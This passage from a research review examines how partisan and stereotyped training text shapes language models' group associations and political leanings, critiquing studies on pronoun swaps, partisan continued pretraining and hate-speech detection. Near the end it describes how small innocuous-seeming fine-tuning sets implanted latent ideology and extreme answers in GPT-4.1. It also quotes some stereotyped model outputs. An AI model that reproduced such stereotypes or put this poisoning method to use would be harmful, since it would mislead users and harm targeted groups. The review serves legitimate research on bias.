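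This makes neutral prompts a poor test. A model whose predictions depend on the prompt's style and one whose predictions don't would both give 3.6% on a neutral prompt, so only a partisan prompt would distinguish them. Testing only neutral prompts could miss the stronger association that appears when a user writes like a right-leaning columnist. It would also overstate the association for a user who writes like a left-leaning one, since 3.6% is more than twice the 1.5% for that style. Neutral prompts about immigration are also hard to write, because most of the available words suggest a political leaning.

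### Changing the pronouns in a corpus

If the frequency argument is right, changing the text should change the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested this with pronouns in *Pythia*. They had trained models of different sizes on The Pile, all on the same text in the same order, and had saved 154 copies of each during training. For four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, they went back to a saved copy and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, 7% of the total, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the one with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did the same for the last 21% of training.

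The original and repeated runs used the same documents in the same order, so the pronouns are by far the most likely cause of any difference between the resulting models. Comparing models trained on two different corpora would have mixed the effect of pronouns with the effects of all the other differences between the corpora.

WinoBias tests which pronouns a model matches to people with given jobs. For example, the model reads about a mover greeting a librarian and chooses whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and a model with no bias either way scores 0.5. The swap lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

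The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Those scores also fell, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

This is good evidence that training text can cause a gender association, but it is less clear what the models learned. A model that answered "her" to everything would be right about librarians and wrong about movers, so it would also score about 0.5. That could explain a fall towards 0.5 without any change in how the model links particular jobs to women, but not easily the largest model's move past 0.5.

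The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models were changing or the test was unreliable. They trained each model only once because they estimated that 25 repetitions would cost about $10 million. Replacing masculine pronouns throughout 21 billion tokens is a much bigger change than adding or removing a few news sites, so experiments with partisan outlets are needed to measure their effect.

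### Tracing an association to documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for the documents behind an association. They used GloVe, a method of training word embeddings that fits word counts directly. Its loss is:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i. The lists of numbers wᵢ and uⱼ represent the two words, bᵢ and cⱼ are adjustments for each word, and f gives more weight to common pairs. Deleting a document lowers some counts, and Brunet and colleagues found a quick way to estimate the resulting change in the embeddings without retraining them.

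Brunet and colleagues applied this method to 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The embeddings linked men with science and women with the arts, with an effect size of 1.14 on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Most single articles had almost no estimated effect on the WEAT score, too little to check because scores vary between training runs. The researchers therefore deleted sets of articles and retrained the embeddings. Their estimates closely matched the measured changes, with an r² of at least 0.985 (1 would be a perfect match).

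Deleting 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. The articles that strengthened it most included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy was among those that weakened it most.

Plain counting was much worse at finding such documents. In a corpus of Simple English Wikipedia articles, deleting the 10 documents picked by a PMI-based method reduced the WEAT score by 4%, while deleting the 10 picked by the new method reduced it by 40%. Some influential *Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. A search for sentences containing both "immigrants" and "illegal" could miss influential pages for the same reason.

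The 0.07% result has two limitations. First, many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can greatly change a rare word's vector. The reversal therefore partly reflects a weakness in WEAT. Second, the researchers chose the articles for their effect on the score. When they deleted random sets instead, only two out of 36 made a significant difference, both in the smaller Wikipedia corpus. A partisan site's influence probably lies between these two cases, because its pages are neither random nor selected for maximum effect. Its influence could be greater for terms that are rare in the rest of the corpus.

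### How closely models follow their corpora

Neither experiment shows how closely an ordinary model's associations match its corpus. For *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), Ali, Panda and colleagues trained 12 small BERT models in four sizes on English text from Common Crawl, Wikipedia or both. They gave the models sentences about roughly 50 groups with the last word missing, then used a sentiment classifier to score the 20 most likely words for each sentence.

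The models trained on Common Crawl produced the most negative words and those trained on Wikipedia the fewest. Sentences about almost every group were also more negative in Common Crawl itself than in Wikipedia. The larger models were generally more negative than the smaller ones. "Muslim", "elderly" and "deaf" were the most frequent outliers, and the Common Crawl models completed one sentence as "Muslim people are dangerous".

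That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ali and colleagues used the same classifier on the corpora and on the models' output, so it could have misjudged sentences about a group in both. Wikipedia also differs from Common Crawl in many ways besides its tone towards groups.

In their gender results, larger models trained on Wikipedia linked jobs with "he" or "she" slightly more strongly than smaller ones did, but larger models trained on Common Crawl seemed to do so less strongly. This may be because larger models fit each corpus better. For instance, Wikipedia used masculine pronouns with "professor" significantly more often than Common Crawl did, though Common Crawl used feminine ones more with "nurse".

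*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile. It then measured how readily models trained on The Pile, including the Pythia family, completed sentences stating that patients with each disease are usually from a certain group. If the models followed the counts, both measures should rank the groups in the same order, but the rankings matched poorly.

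| | Ranking by counts in The Pile | Ranking by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Top racial or ethnic group | White, for 87 of 89 diseases | Mostly Black or White; generally poor agreement with the counts |
| Second from bottom | Indigenous, for 86 of 89 | Hispanic, for almost all |
| Bottom | Pacific Islander | Pacific Islander |
| Top gender | Male, for 59 of 89 | Further from the counts in larger models |

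The models did not follow the counts more closely for diseases that the corpus mentioned often. For the 15 diseases with usable American health statistics, the models' rankings matched the groups' actual rates of disease even less closely than they matched the counts, with almost no correlation. These results only weakly support the claim in Chen and colleagues' introduction that the models' outputs align with differences in the corpus.

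The counting method may partly explain the mismatch. The program counted "white" in "white blood cells" the same way as "white" in "white patients", which would push White up the list for many diseases. The rankings also used raw counts, which favour common words, instead of comparing them with chance as PMI does. Even the agreement about Pacific Islanders may only reflect how rare the term is. And the frequency argument is about which word follows a particular phrase, whereas the study counted words that occur within 250 tokens of each other. The study therefore shows that simple counts can predict a model's output poorly, but it doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its corpus.

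More recent research has also found effects that are hard to predict from the training text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens with models trained on general web text. The healthcare-trained models recommended opioids too often for some ethnic groups, including American Indian patients, and too rarely for the elderly. The web-trained models had different patterns, which depended on the type of model as well as the corpus.

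*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) reports a similar surprise with Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining on Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers expected Latxa's job recommendations to depend less on gender than Llama 2's, but when the United States was the host country, Latxa's were up to four times further from an even split. However, Latxa began as a mostly English model and the researchers prompted it in English, so the result may be weak evidence about Basque text.

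### Amplification and attenuation

A model amplifies an association if it appears more strongly in the output than in the corpus, and attenuates it if it appears more weakly. This can happen even when the model's probabilities match the corpus perfectly, because a program still has to choose a word from them. Chang and Bergen describe several ways of choosing. Greedy sampling always takes the likeliest word. Temperature sampling draws a word at random after adjusting the probabilities, usually with this formula:

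r(w) = q(w)^(1/τ) / Σ q(v)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. A temperature τ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability toward words that were already likely.

Suppose "undocumented" appears in 50 of the 2,000 right-leaning sentences about immigrants, and in 360 of the 6,000 left-leaning ones. If a model must choose between "illegal" and "undocumented", it picks "illegal" this often:

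| Prompt | Share in the corpus | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning style | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Left-leaning style | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| No clue to the source | 41% | 33% | 0% |

Greedy sampling always picks the most likely word. A tester using it would see "illegal" every time with a right-leaning prompt, which gives the word an 80% probability, and never with a neutral prompt, which gives it 41%.

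A forced choice between two answers can have the same effect. UnifiedQA, the model that Dodge and colleagues tested, had to pick one of two people for each question. If it always gave the person from one group a probability of 52%, it would name that group every time. The size of its preference therefore cannot be compared with the 7.5-point gap in positive wording between "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4.

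That gap is based on plenty of text, with 3.4 million emotionally charged words near "Jewish" and 1.2 million near "Arab". But Dodge and colleagues compared the wording for only two of the 15 groups, and they picked those two because the model's answers about them were among the most lopsided. Ranking all 15 groups by the wording around them in C4 and by the model's answers would have tested the link much better.

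Training can amplify an association too. According to Biderman and colleagues, one of the best-established findings about bias in deep learning is that models tend to be more extreme than their training data. Ali and colleagues suggest that a model may use gender as a shortcut. For instance, it might write "she" for any nurse, even when the rest of the sentence should determine the pronoun. A model can also weaken an association by failing to learn it. If a small model hardly distinguishes immigrants from tourists, it will underpredict "illegal" for immigrants and overpredict it for tourists, relative to the training data.

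Larger models should have less trouble with such distinctions, and some evidence suggests that they track word counts better. When Biderman and colleagues gave their models multiplication problems with four worked examples, the model with 12 billion parameters did better on numbers that were common in its training text. The gap in accuracy between the most and least common numbers grew from 13 to 76 percentage points during training. A model with 160 million parameters finished training with a gap of only 9 points. But the small models could hardly do arithmetic, so their accuracy could not differ much between common and rare numbers. For gender, *Cross-Care* suggests that larger models track word counts less well.

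In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) asked versions of Olmo 3 to write stories about invented people, giving only their occupation and education. The models made the characters women more often than American workforce figures would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character further above the base model's. The fine-tuning text had only a 7.7% surplus of female words, which Gadhia considers too small to explain the effect.

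An overall surplus is a rough guide, since it doesn't show which occupations the female words accompanied, and sampling can turn a small majority into a large one. Later in post-training, reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole answers that score well, and its loss doesn't train the model to match the word frequencies of any corpus.

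## Experiments that train models on partisan text

Swapping pronouns in The Pile changed how the Pythia models linked jobs with gender, but news sites don't publish text altered in this way. Several teams have studied the effect of ordinary partisan writing with continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further to predict text from a chosen set of documents. They train one copy of a model on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, then give both the same test.

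### What the design can show

Both copies start with identical parameters, so nothing in the original corpus can explain a difference between them. If the copy trained on right-leaning text produces more insulting words about women, the cause must be the added text or chance. Repeating the training a few times with different random settings would show how much of the difference is due to chance. A difference found this way is much stronger evidence than finding that a model and its corpus lean the same way.

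Two partisan corpora differ in topics, dates and sentence length as well as in attitudes, and any of these could change the model's predictions. Further training changes a model even when the text is neutral, so a careful experiment includes a copy trained on centrist or non-political text.

A bigger problem is that the experiments train each copy on only one side's text, which has a much larger effect than a small change to a mixed corpus. Under ideal conditions, a copy trained for long enough on the invented right-leaning corpus would give "illegal" a probability of 10% in sentences about immigrants, and a copy trained on the left-leaning one would give it 1.5%, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. If a developer instead mixed the two and raised the right-leaning share from 25% to 26%, the probability would rise from 3.63% to 3.71%, one hundredth of that gap. Real corpora are also mixed. Ceron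 and colleagues found between 1.6 and 6.2 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the corpus.

The order of training probably also matters. In these experiments the partisan text comes last, so no later text can dilute its effect. In pretraining, billions of tokens of unrelated text may follow a partisan column. Continued pretraining can therefore show that partisan text is able to change a model's associations, but not how much of an existing model's behaviour comes from the partisan pages in its corpus.

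### Stereotypes after training on five outlets

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, trained five small models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on American and British news. They used AllSides ratings to choose five outlets: Breitbart on the far right, Fox News on the right, Reuters in the center, the *Guardian* on the left and the *New Yorker* on the far left. They trained each copy of a model on 4,354 articles from a single outlet, in one pass.

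To draw out stereotypes, they gave the models questions with a missing word, such as "Why are parents so ___?", and collected the 200 likeliest completions. They ranked these words by how typical they were of the group:

typicality = log [ P(word | group named) / P(word | group hidden) ]

This score has the same form as pointwise mutual information (PMI), with a model's probabilities in place of word counts. "Strict" scores highly for parents if the model gives it a higher probability for parents than for an unnamed group. The question is worded as if the group has some striking trait, so the model cannot answer that parents are much like anyone else.

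When RoBERTa was trained on Fox News, its top words for women gained "late", "insecure" and "entitled" and lost "interesting" and "equal". Its top words for Black people gained "bitter", "rude" and "stubborn" and lost "misunderstood" and "powerful". The model produced "violent" for Black women after training on Fox News or Breitbart, but not after training on the other three outlets. It described police officers as "polite" and "loyal" after training on Fox News, and as "deadly" and "inept" after training on the *New Yorker*.

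Not every change matched the outlets' politics. "Racist" became a typical word for White Americans after training on either the *Guardian* or Breitbart, but not after training on the other outlets. One might have used the word to report racism and the other to complain about accusations of it, but Choenni and colleagues didn't trace the word back to the articles.

They also measured which emotions the predicted words expressed, using a dictionary that links about 14,000 words with emotions such as anger, fear and joy. They then compared each group's emotion profile before and after training. Training on Reuters, the centrist outlet, changed BERT's profiles more than training on any other outlet in eight of nine categories of groups. For gender, the correlation with the original profiles fell by 0.63 after training on Reuters, 0.47 after the *New Yorker*, 0.30 after Fox News and 0.23 after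 Breitbart. The size of a change is evidently a poor measure of how partisan the text was. Wire reports may simply differ more from the books and Wikipedia articles on which BERT was first trained.

Choenni and colleagues selected a few interesting examples for their word lists, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions about the newspapers from them. They don't report training a second copy of a model on the same outlet, which would have shown how many of these adjectives change by chance. Their groups included Muslims, immigrants and transgender people, but they don't report separate word changes for any of the three.

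Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on larger models. Choenni and colleagues lacked the resources to train even the "large" versions of their five models, which have a few hundred million parameters. The results might well differ, because the large and base versions had almost unrelated emotion profiles before the news training, even though they had learned from the same text.

### Political leaning after training on news and Reddit

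In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced the effects of partisan text from a model's political answers to its mistakes on a practical task. They built left, center and right corpora from news sites, and another three from Reddit. They sorted news articles by AllSides ratings and Reddit posts by published lists of partisan forums. The center Reddit corpus came from forums that weren't about politics. They also removed posts that a classifier judged hateful, because they wanted to study the effects of respectable partisan text.

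The left-leaning Reddit corpus had about 797,000 posts, or 35 million tokens. That is roughly a thousandth of the text RoBERTa originally trained on, although the added training could go through the Reddit corpus up to 20 times.

Feng and colleagues then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning text generally moved RoBERTa and GPT-2 towards the left or liberal end, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text.

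Most of the other shifts were small. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. News text changed the economic score more, by 0.90 on average compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes of either scale.

Small shifts on this questionnaire are hard to interpret. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the questionnaire's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that a model answering at random scores near the center and so looks moderate, while one that agrees with everything can drift towards an edge. They also gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the result.

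Feng and colleagues scored RoBERTa by whether it completed "I ___ with this statement" with words like "agree" or words like "disagree". Training on a forum full of arguments might make "disagree" more likely whatever the statement was, which could affect the RoBERTa result. This is unlikely to explain everything, because the left and right copies moved in different directions, but it makes the exact distances doubtful.

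### Hate-speech detection by target group

Feng and colleagues used the same labelled examples to train the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies to recognise hate speech, a practical task that doesn't depend on the questionnaire. On a test set of about 64,000 posts, the original scored 88.7% and the partisan copies between 88.3% and 88.8%. Each score is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful posts and its accuracy on harmless ones. A developer who looked only at these overall scores would see hardly any effect of partisan training.

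The scores for individual target groups differed more:

| Target of the post | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
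| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues concluded that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups. The table fits the first claim well. Both left-leaning copies beat both right-leaning ones when the targets were Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian or Latino people, or women, though some gaps were tiny.

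The second half has weaker support. Right-leaning news produced the best score for men and right-leaning Reddit the worst, and the gap between them is the largest in any row. For Christians, only the copy trained on right-leaning news stands out. The per-group scores also have no margins of error. The overall scores varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, and scores for a single group should vary more because they are based on fewer posts. A half-point gap in one row is therefore weak evidence, but gaps in the same direction across six rows are less likely to be due to chance.

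Where the left-leaning copies did better, the right-leaning ones didn't necessarily miss more hate speech. An appendix separates the errors using recall, the share of hateful posts that a model catches, and precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

| Copy trained on | Muslims: recall | Muslims: precision | Women: recall | Women: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 85.1 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
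| Left-leaning Reddit | 86.5 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| Right-leaning news | 85.4 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 89.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 74.7 |

The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit caught the most hate speech against Muslims and against women, but it also wrongly flagged the most harmless posts, which lowered its accuracy. If 300 of 1,000 posts about Muslims were hateful, about the proportion in the dataset, this copy would catch 268 of them and wrongly flag 76 harmless posts. The copy trained on left-leaning news would catch 255 and wrongly flag 56.

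The copy trained on left-leaning Reddit showed a similar pattern for white targets, with the highest recall (75.9%) and the lowest precision (75.6%). One possible explanation, which Feng and colleagues didn't test, is that each copy had trained on a lot of heated writing about the group in question, so that the group's name alone made a post look more hostile.

All four copies caught between 87% and 88% of the hate speech against Asian people. The paper's examples give a different impression. In one atypical case, both right-leaning copies missed a post attacking "race mixing with asians" that both left-leaning copies caught. The difference between misses and false alarms matters for a website that uses such a model as a moderator. More misses would leave Muslims exposed to abuse, while more false alarms would delete ordinary posts about Muslims, some of them presumably by Muslims.

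The table has no row for immigrants and includes transgender people in the LGBTQ+ row. Combining the partisan copies raised the overall score to 90.2%, and Feng and colleagues attribute this to the copies' different perspectives. But combining several models usually improves accuracy anyway, and the researchers don't report a combination of non-partisan copies for comparison.

### Political roles as a substitute for training

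Researchers have studied hate-speech detection in larger models mostly by telling a model to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person, which takes far less compute than training it on partisan text. No one seems to have repeated the full experiment, with partisan training followed by group-by-group scores, on a model much larger than RoBERTa.

*SubData* (2024) reports that three models flagged more posts as hate speech in a left-wing role than in a right-wing one. The left-wing role seemed to make the models stricter overall rather than more protective of particular groups. The models also differed widely from one another. Averaged over both roles, the Llama model flagged 49% of the hate speech and the Qwen model flagged 20%.

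Model size may change the pattern. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged more content when assigned a left-wing role, whichever political group was under attack. A 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen were more sensitive to attacks on their assigned side. Debevc and colleagues also assigned political roles to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and found that the roles affected hate-speech detection only modestly compared with model size and the group under attack.

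Prompting a model to play a partisan role is a poor substitute for training it on partisan text. In the RoBERTa experiment, both right-leaning copies flagged more posts about Muslims and women than either left-leaning copy did, the opposite of what we would expect if left-leaning models were stricter in general. A role prompt shows what a model predicts a right-wing person would flag, which may have little to do with how training on right-leaning text changes what the model itself flags.

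### Partisan tweets and survey ratings

The experiments above compare models with each other, so they can't show whether a model trained on one side's text reproduces that side's actual attitudes. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) used a survey to test this in *CommunityLM*. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats, identifying users' parties from the politicians they followed. The tweets run up to the day the survey began, in April 2020.

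In the survey, 3,080 Americans had rated 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. For each person or group, Jiang and colleagues had both copies complete a phrase such as "Feminists are the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The copy with the higher average score should be the one for the party that gave the higher rating.

| Item in the survey | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating | Democratic tweets with the phrase | Republican tweets with the phrase |
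|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants | 56 | 26 | 251 | 2,233 |
| Transgender people | 63 | 35 | 165 | 38 |
| Feminists | 62 | 34 | 351 | 628 |
| White people | 71 | 77 | 3,625 | 1,862 |

With the best wording, the two copies identified the more favourable party for 97.3% of the items, averaged over five runs. Always guessing "Democrats" would have scored 70%. The only item they got wrong was white people, whom the two parties rated similarly. They were right about illegal immigrants, feminists and transgender people, but the list didn't include Muslims or women.

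This is good evidence that partisan text can carry an attitude to a group into a model, but the test was easy. It measured only which party was warmer, not by how much, and the parties' ratings of most items were far apart. Jiang and colleagues also tried a method without a language model, searching the tweets for each name and averaging the sentiment of the results. This scored 93.3%, which differs from the model's score by about one item out of 30. The search got "illegal immigrants" wrong, so the model may have learned something about attitudes to that group that the keyword search missed.

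About 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's were word-for-word copies of tweets in the training data. Each model was trained on its tweets ten times, far more repetition than a typical web page gets in pretraining.

One result in an appendix may be more relevant to web corpora, which contain text from both sides. Jiang and colleagues trained another copy on all the tweets together and began each prompt with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Depending on the wording, it scored between 38% and 55%, worse than GPT-2 without any training on tweets. They suspect that the two sides' sentiments cancelled out. Alternatively, the model may have learned both styles, but the prompts may not have elicited either, since few people begin a tweet by stating their party. Prompts written in each side's own vocabulary would have helped distinguish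 these explanations.

GPT-3 Curie, a much larger model, reached 93.3% with its best prompt and no partisan training. It had apparently learned a good deal about the parties' attitudes from its ordinary training data. No one seems to have repeated the training experiment itself on a larger model.

### News about LGBTQ people and supportive tweets

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) give the best available evidence about transgender people in *WinoQueer*, though they didn't compare left-leaning with right-leaning text. They asked 295 LGBTQ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ identity, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender (not transgender) people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ people,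 so 50 means no preference.

The researchers then trained 16 models on two corpora with about the same number of sentences, one of 118,894 American news articles on LGBTQ subjects and the other of 4.3 million tweets. The average score was 66.5 before this training, 57.2 after the news articles and 49.5 after the tweets. An earlier paper from the team, *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), had also reported the highest score before training and the lowest after the tweets.

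The average of 49.5 after the tweets is close to the ideal of 50, but several models overshot. Eight of the 16 scored below 50, meaning that they assigned the stereotypes a higher probability for straight or cisgender people. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, fell from 66.2 to 36.7. The average distance from 50, in either direction, was 16.5 points before training, 9.2 after the news and 7.5 after the tweets, so by this measure the tweets were only slightly better than the news. The news articles also made BLOOM-560m considerably worse, raising its score from 65.1 to 73.9.

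Felkner and colleagues interpret the results as a contrast between outsiders writing about a community and members writing about themselves, but they didn't verify who wrote the tweets. They searched for the bill numbers of legislation restricting transgender rights and for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, many of which were common among opponents of those bills. The corpus therefore selects for a political position at least as much as for identity. It could easily include tweets by straight supporters, and it would leave out transgender people's tweets about unrelated subjects.

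On that reading, the experiment shows that a large dose of mostly supportive political text can reverse a model's preference for hostile sentences about LGBTQ people. It didn't include a corpus from the bills' supporters or divide the news articles by their outlets' leanings, so it can't show how right-leaning coverage would affect the model. The scores are also for sentences like "LGBTQ people are sinful", which are much cruder than what most newspapers print.

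The 2023 experiment extended the team's earlier test to more models, but the largest had only 1.5 billion parameters. Felkner and colleagues measured the bias of models with up to 7.1 billion parameters without training them on either corpus. Those larger models were similarly biased, but it is unknown whether the same tweets would change them as much.

### Larger models and narrower text

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) comes closest to repeating the political part of Feng and colleagues' experiment on bigger models. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a conservative social network, and left-leaning posts from Reddit. Training on the plain posts was an inefficient way to shift a model's answers on the Political Compass Test.

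Turning the posts into questions and answers worked. Agiza and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3-70B, discard weak posts and write an instruction to go with each of the rest. In another version, it also wrote the answers, one that fitted the desired ideology and one that opposed it. Training on a few thousand such examples moved the models clearly to the left or the right.

The failure with plain posts is as informative about web corpora as the success with tidy answers, because scraped pages resemble the posts more closely than the answers. The method adjusted only a small fraction of the parameters, and the pages could have more influence during full pretraining, so the result does not establish that larger models resist partisan pages. Agiza and colleagues also measured only political leaning, not how the models described women or immigrants.

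Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, did ask about groups, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each of their training sets had only 50 to 200 questions, with answers written by a language model. One set had right-leaning answers to 200 questions about economics, and another had left-leaning answers to the same questions. A third had answers to 100 questions about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan.

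They then asked open questions such as "What do you think about [group]?" The original model never gave an extreme answer. The version trained on right-leaning economics gave one in 28% of samples, and the version trained on the country fan's answers did so in 51%. When asked about transgender people, another version, trained on a snobbish love of classical music, answered that chromosomes make everyone male or female and that surgery can't change this. Left-leaning training also produced extreme results. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the version trained on left-leaning economics argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

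If these results carry over to web text, removing hostile sentences about a group won't necessarily remove the association. A model could infer what kind of person wrote a page about tax cuts or country music, and then predict what that person would say about transgender people. This would be the same skill that lets a model predict "illegal" more often after a phrase like "pro life", but the cue and the prediction would be further apart. Graham and colleagues also cite an experiment by Terry in which training on preferences for sports teams shifted a model's political beliefs.

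Some of the extreme answers probably have a less political cause, since narrow training seems to have loosened the model's restraint in general. Training on right-leaning economics raised the average extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, and by slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.31, on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. A version trained on false advice about food safety gave extreme answers about groups in 69% of samples, more than the versions trained on economics or country music. GPT-4.1 had restraint to loosen because it had been through post-training, so a base model might react differently.

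Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers moved it to the right on most other topics, and training it on left-leaning ones moved it to the left. An everyday workplace dataset of fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, with an emphasis on diversity, moved the model about 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did.

The effect was weaker on Gemma-3 12B, an open model. The right-leaning economics set produced a shift of 0.04 in Gemma, compared with 0.19 in GPT-4.1, and the left-leaning set produced a shift of 0.09, compared with 0.17. On a benchmark based on opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

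Diluting the partisan text also weakened its effect. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning version still differed significantly from the original in only two of ten political categories. In a web corpus, partisan pages about any one group are mixed with far more other text than in this experiment.

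## Comparing whole corpora with the models trained on them

The experiments with added partisan text do not show how much the partisan pages already in a model's corpus affected the model. Training large models from scratch on different mixtures of text would show this, but few researchers can afford it. Several teams have instead measured the political content of a published corpus and checked whether a model trained on it leans the same way.

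### How far corpora lean left

Ceron and colleagues examined six datasets. Four are pretraining corpora: RefinedWeb, The Pile, Dolma 3, and Dolmino 3, which is a more selective collection used in the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining. The other two contain examples for Olmo 3's post-training. The researchers used random samples because the classifier takes about a day to process 100,000 documents. In an earlier version of the study, two samples from an older release of Dolma gave nearly the same result, with 4.1% and 4.3% of documents leaning left and 1.5% and 1.6% leaning right.

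All six datasets contained more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The pretraining corpora had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the two post-training datasets had 4.47 and 6.29. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right.

The earlier version gave ratios from 2.3 to 12. It covered the corpora of the previous Olmo models, RefinedWeb and The Pile, and it used a different classifier, whose errors alone could have created a left lean. On a set of news articles, that classifier labelled 14.1% of the neutral ones as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. Most web documents are neutral, so if it made errors in the same proportion on them, a balanced corpus could appear to have up to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The four pretraining corpora in that version had ratios of 2.3 to 3.1.

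The newer classifier doesn't seem to have this problem, since it tends to miss left-leaning documents. On news articles, both of the models it combines were correct about 86% of the time when they chose "left", and 81% and 87% of the time when they chose "right". The classifier still finds more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the imbalance is probably real. The exact ratio is less certain, because the test on Dolma documents excluded neutral ones and so couldn't measure how often the classifier mislabels ordinary web pages as left or right.

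Ceron and colleagues also checked the result without a classifier, by counting pages from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb's documents and 1.09% of Dolma 3's, while right-leaning outlets supplied 0.22% and 0.20%. Left-leaning outlets therefore supplied five to six times as many documents, but the list had 74 of them and only 20 right-leaning ones. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one in RefinedWeb, and 1.5 times as many in Dolma 3. The list may accurately reflect the balance of popular news sites, but it leaves out blogs and forums.

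### Why blocking has not tipped corpora to the right

This left lean exists even though PSG Consulting found that right-leaning sites admit more AI crawlers. One reason is that blocking crawlers doesn't remove pages from older crawls.

Much political text also comes from sites that no study of news outlets would cover. In the earlier version's sample of Dolma, the blog platforms BlogSpot and WordPress supplied more political documents than any other source. Among the 25 largest sources, blogs accounted for 17% of all right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones, while prominent news outlets accounted for 7% and 11%. The right-leaning sources also included the forum FreeRepublic, which, like the blogs, is unaffected when a newspaper blocks crawlers.

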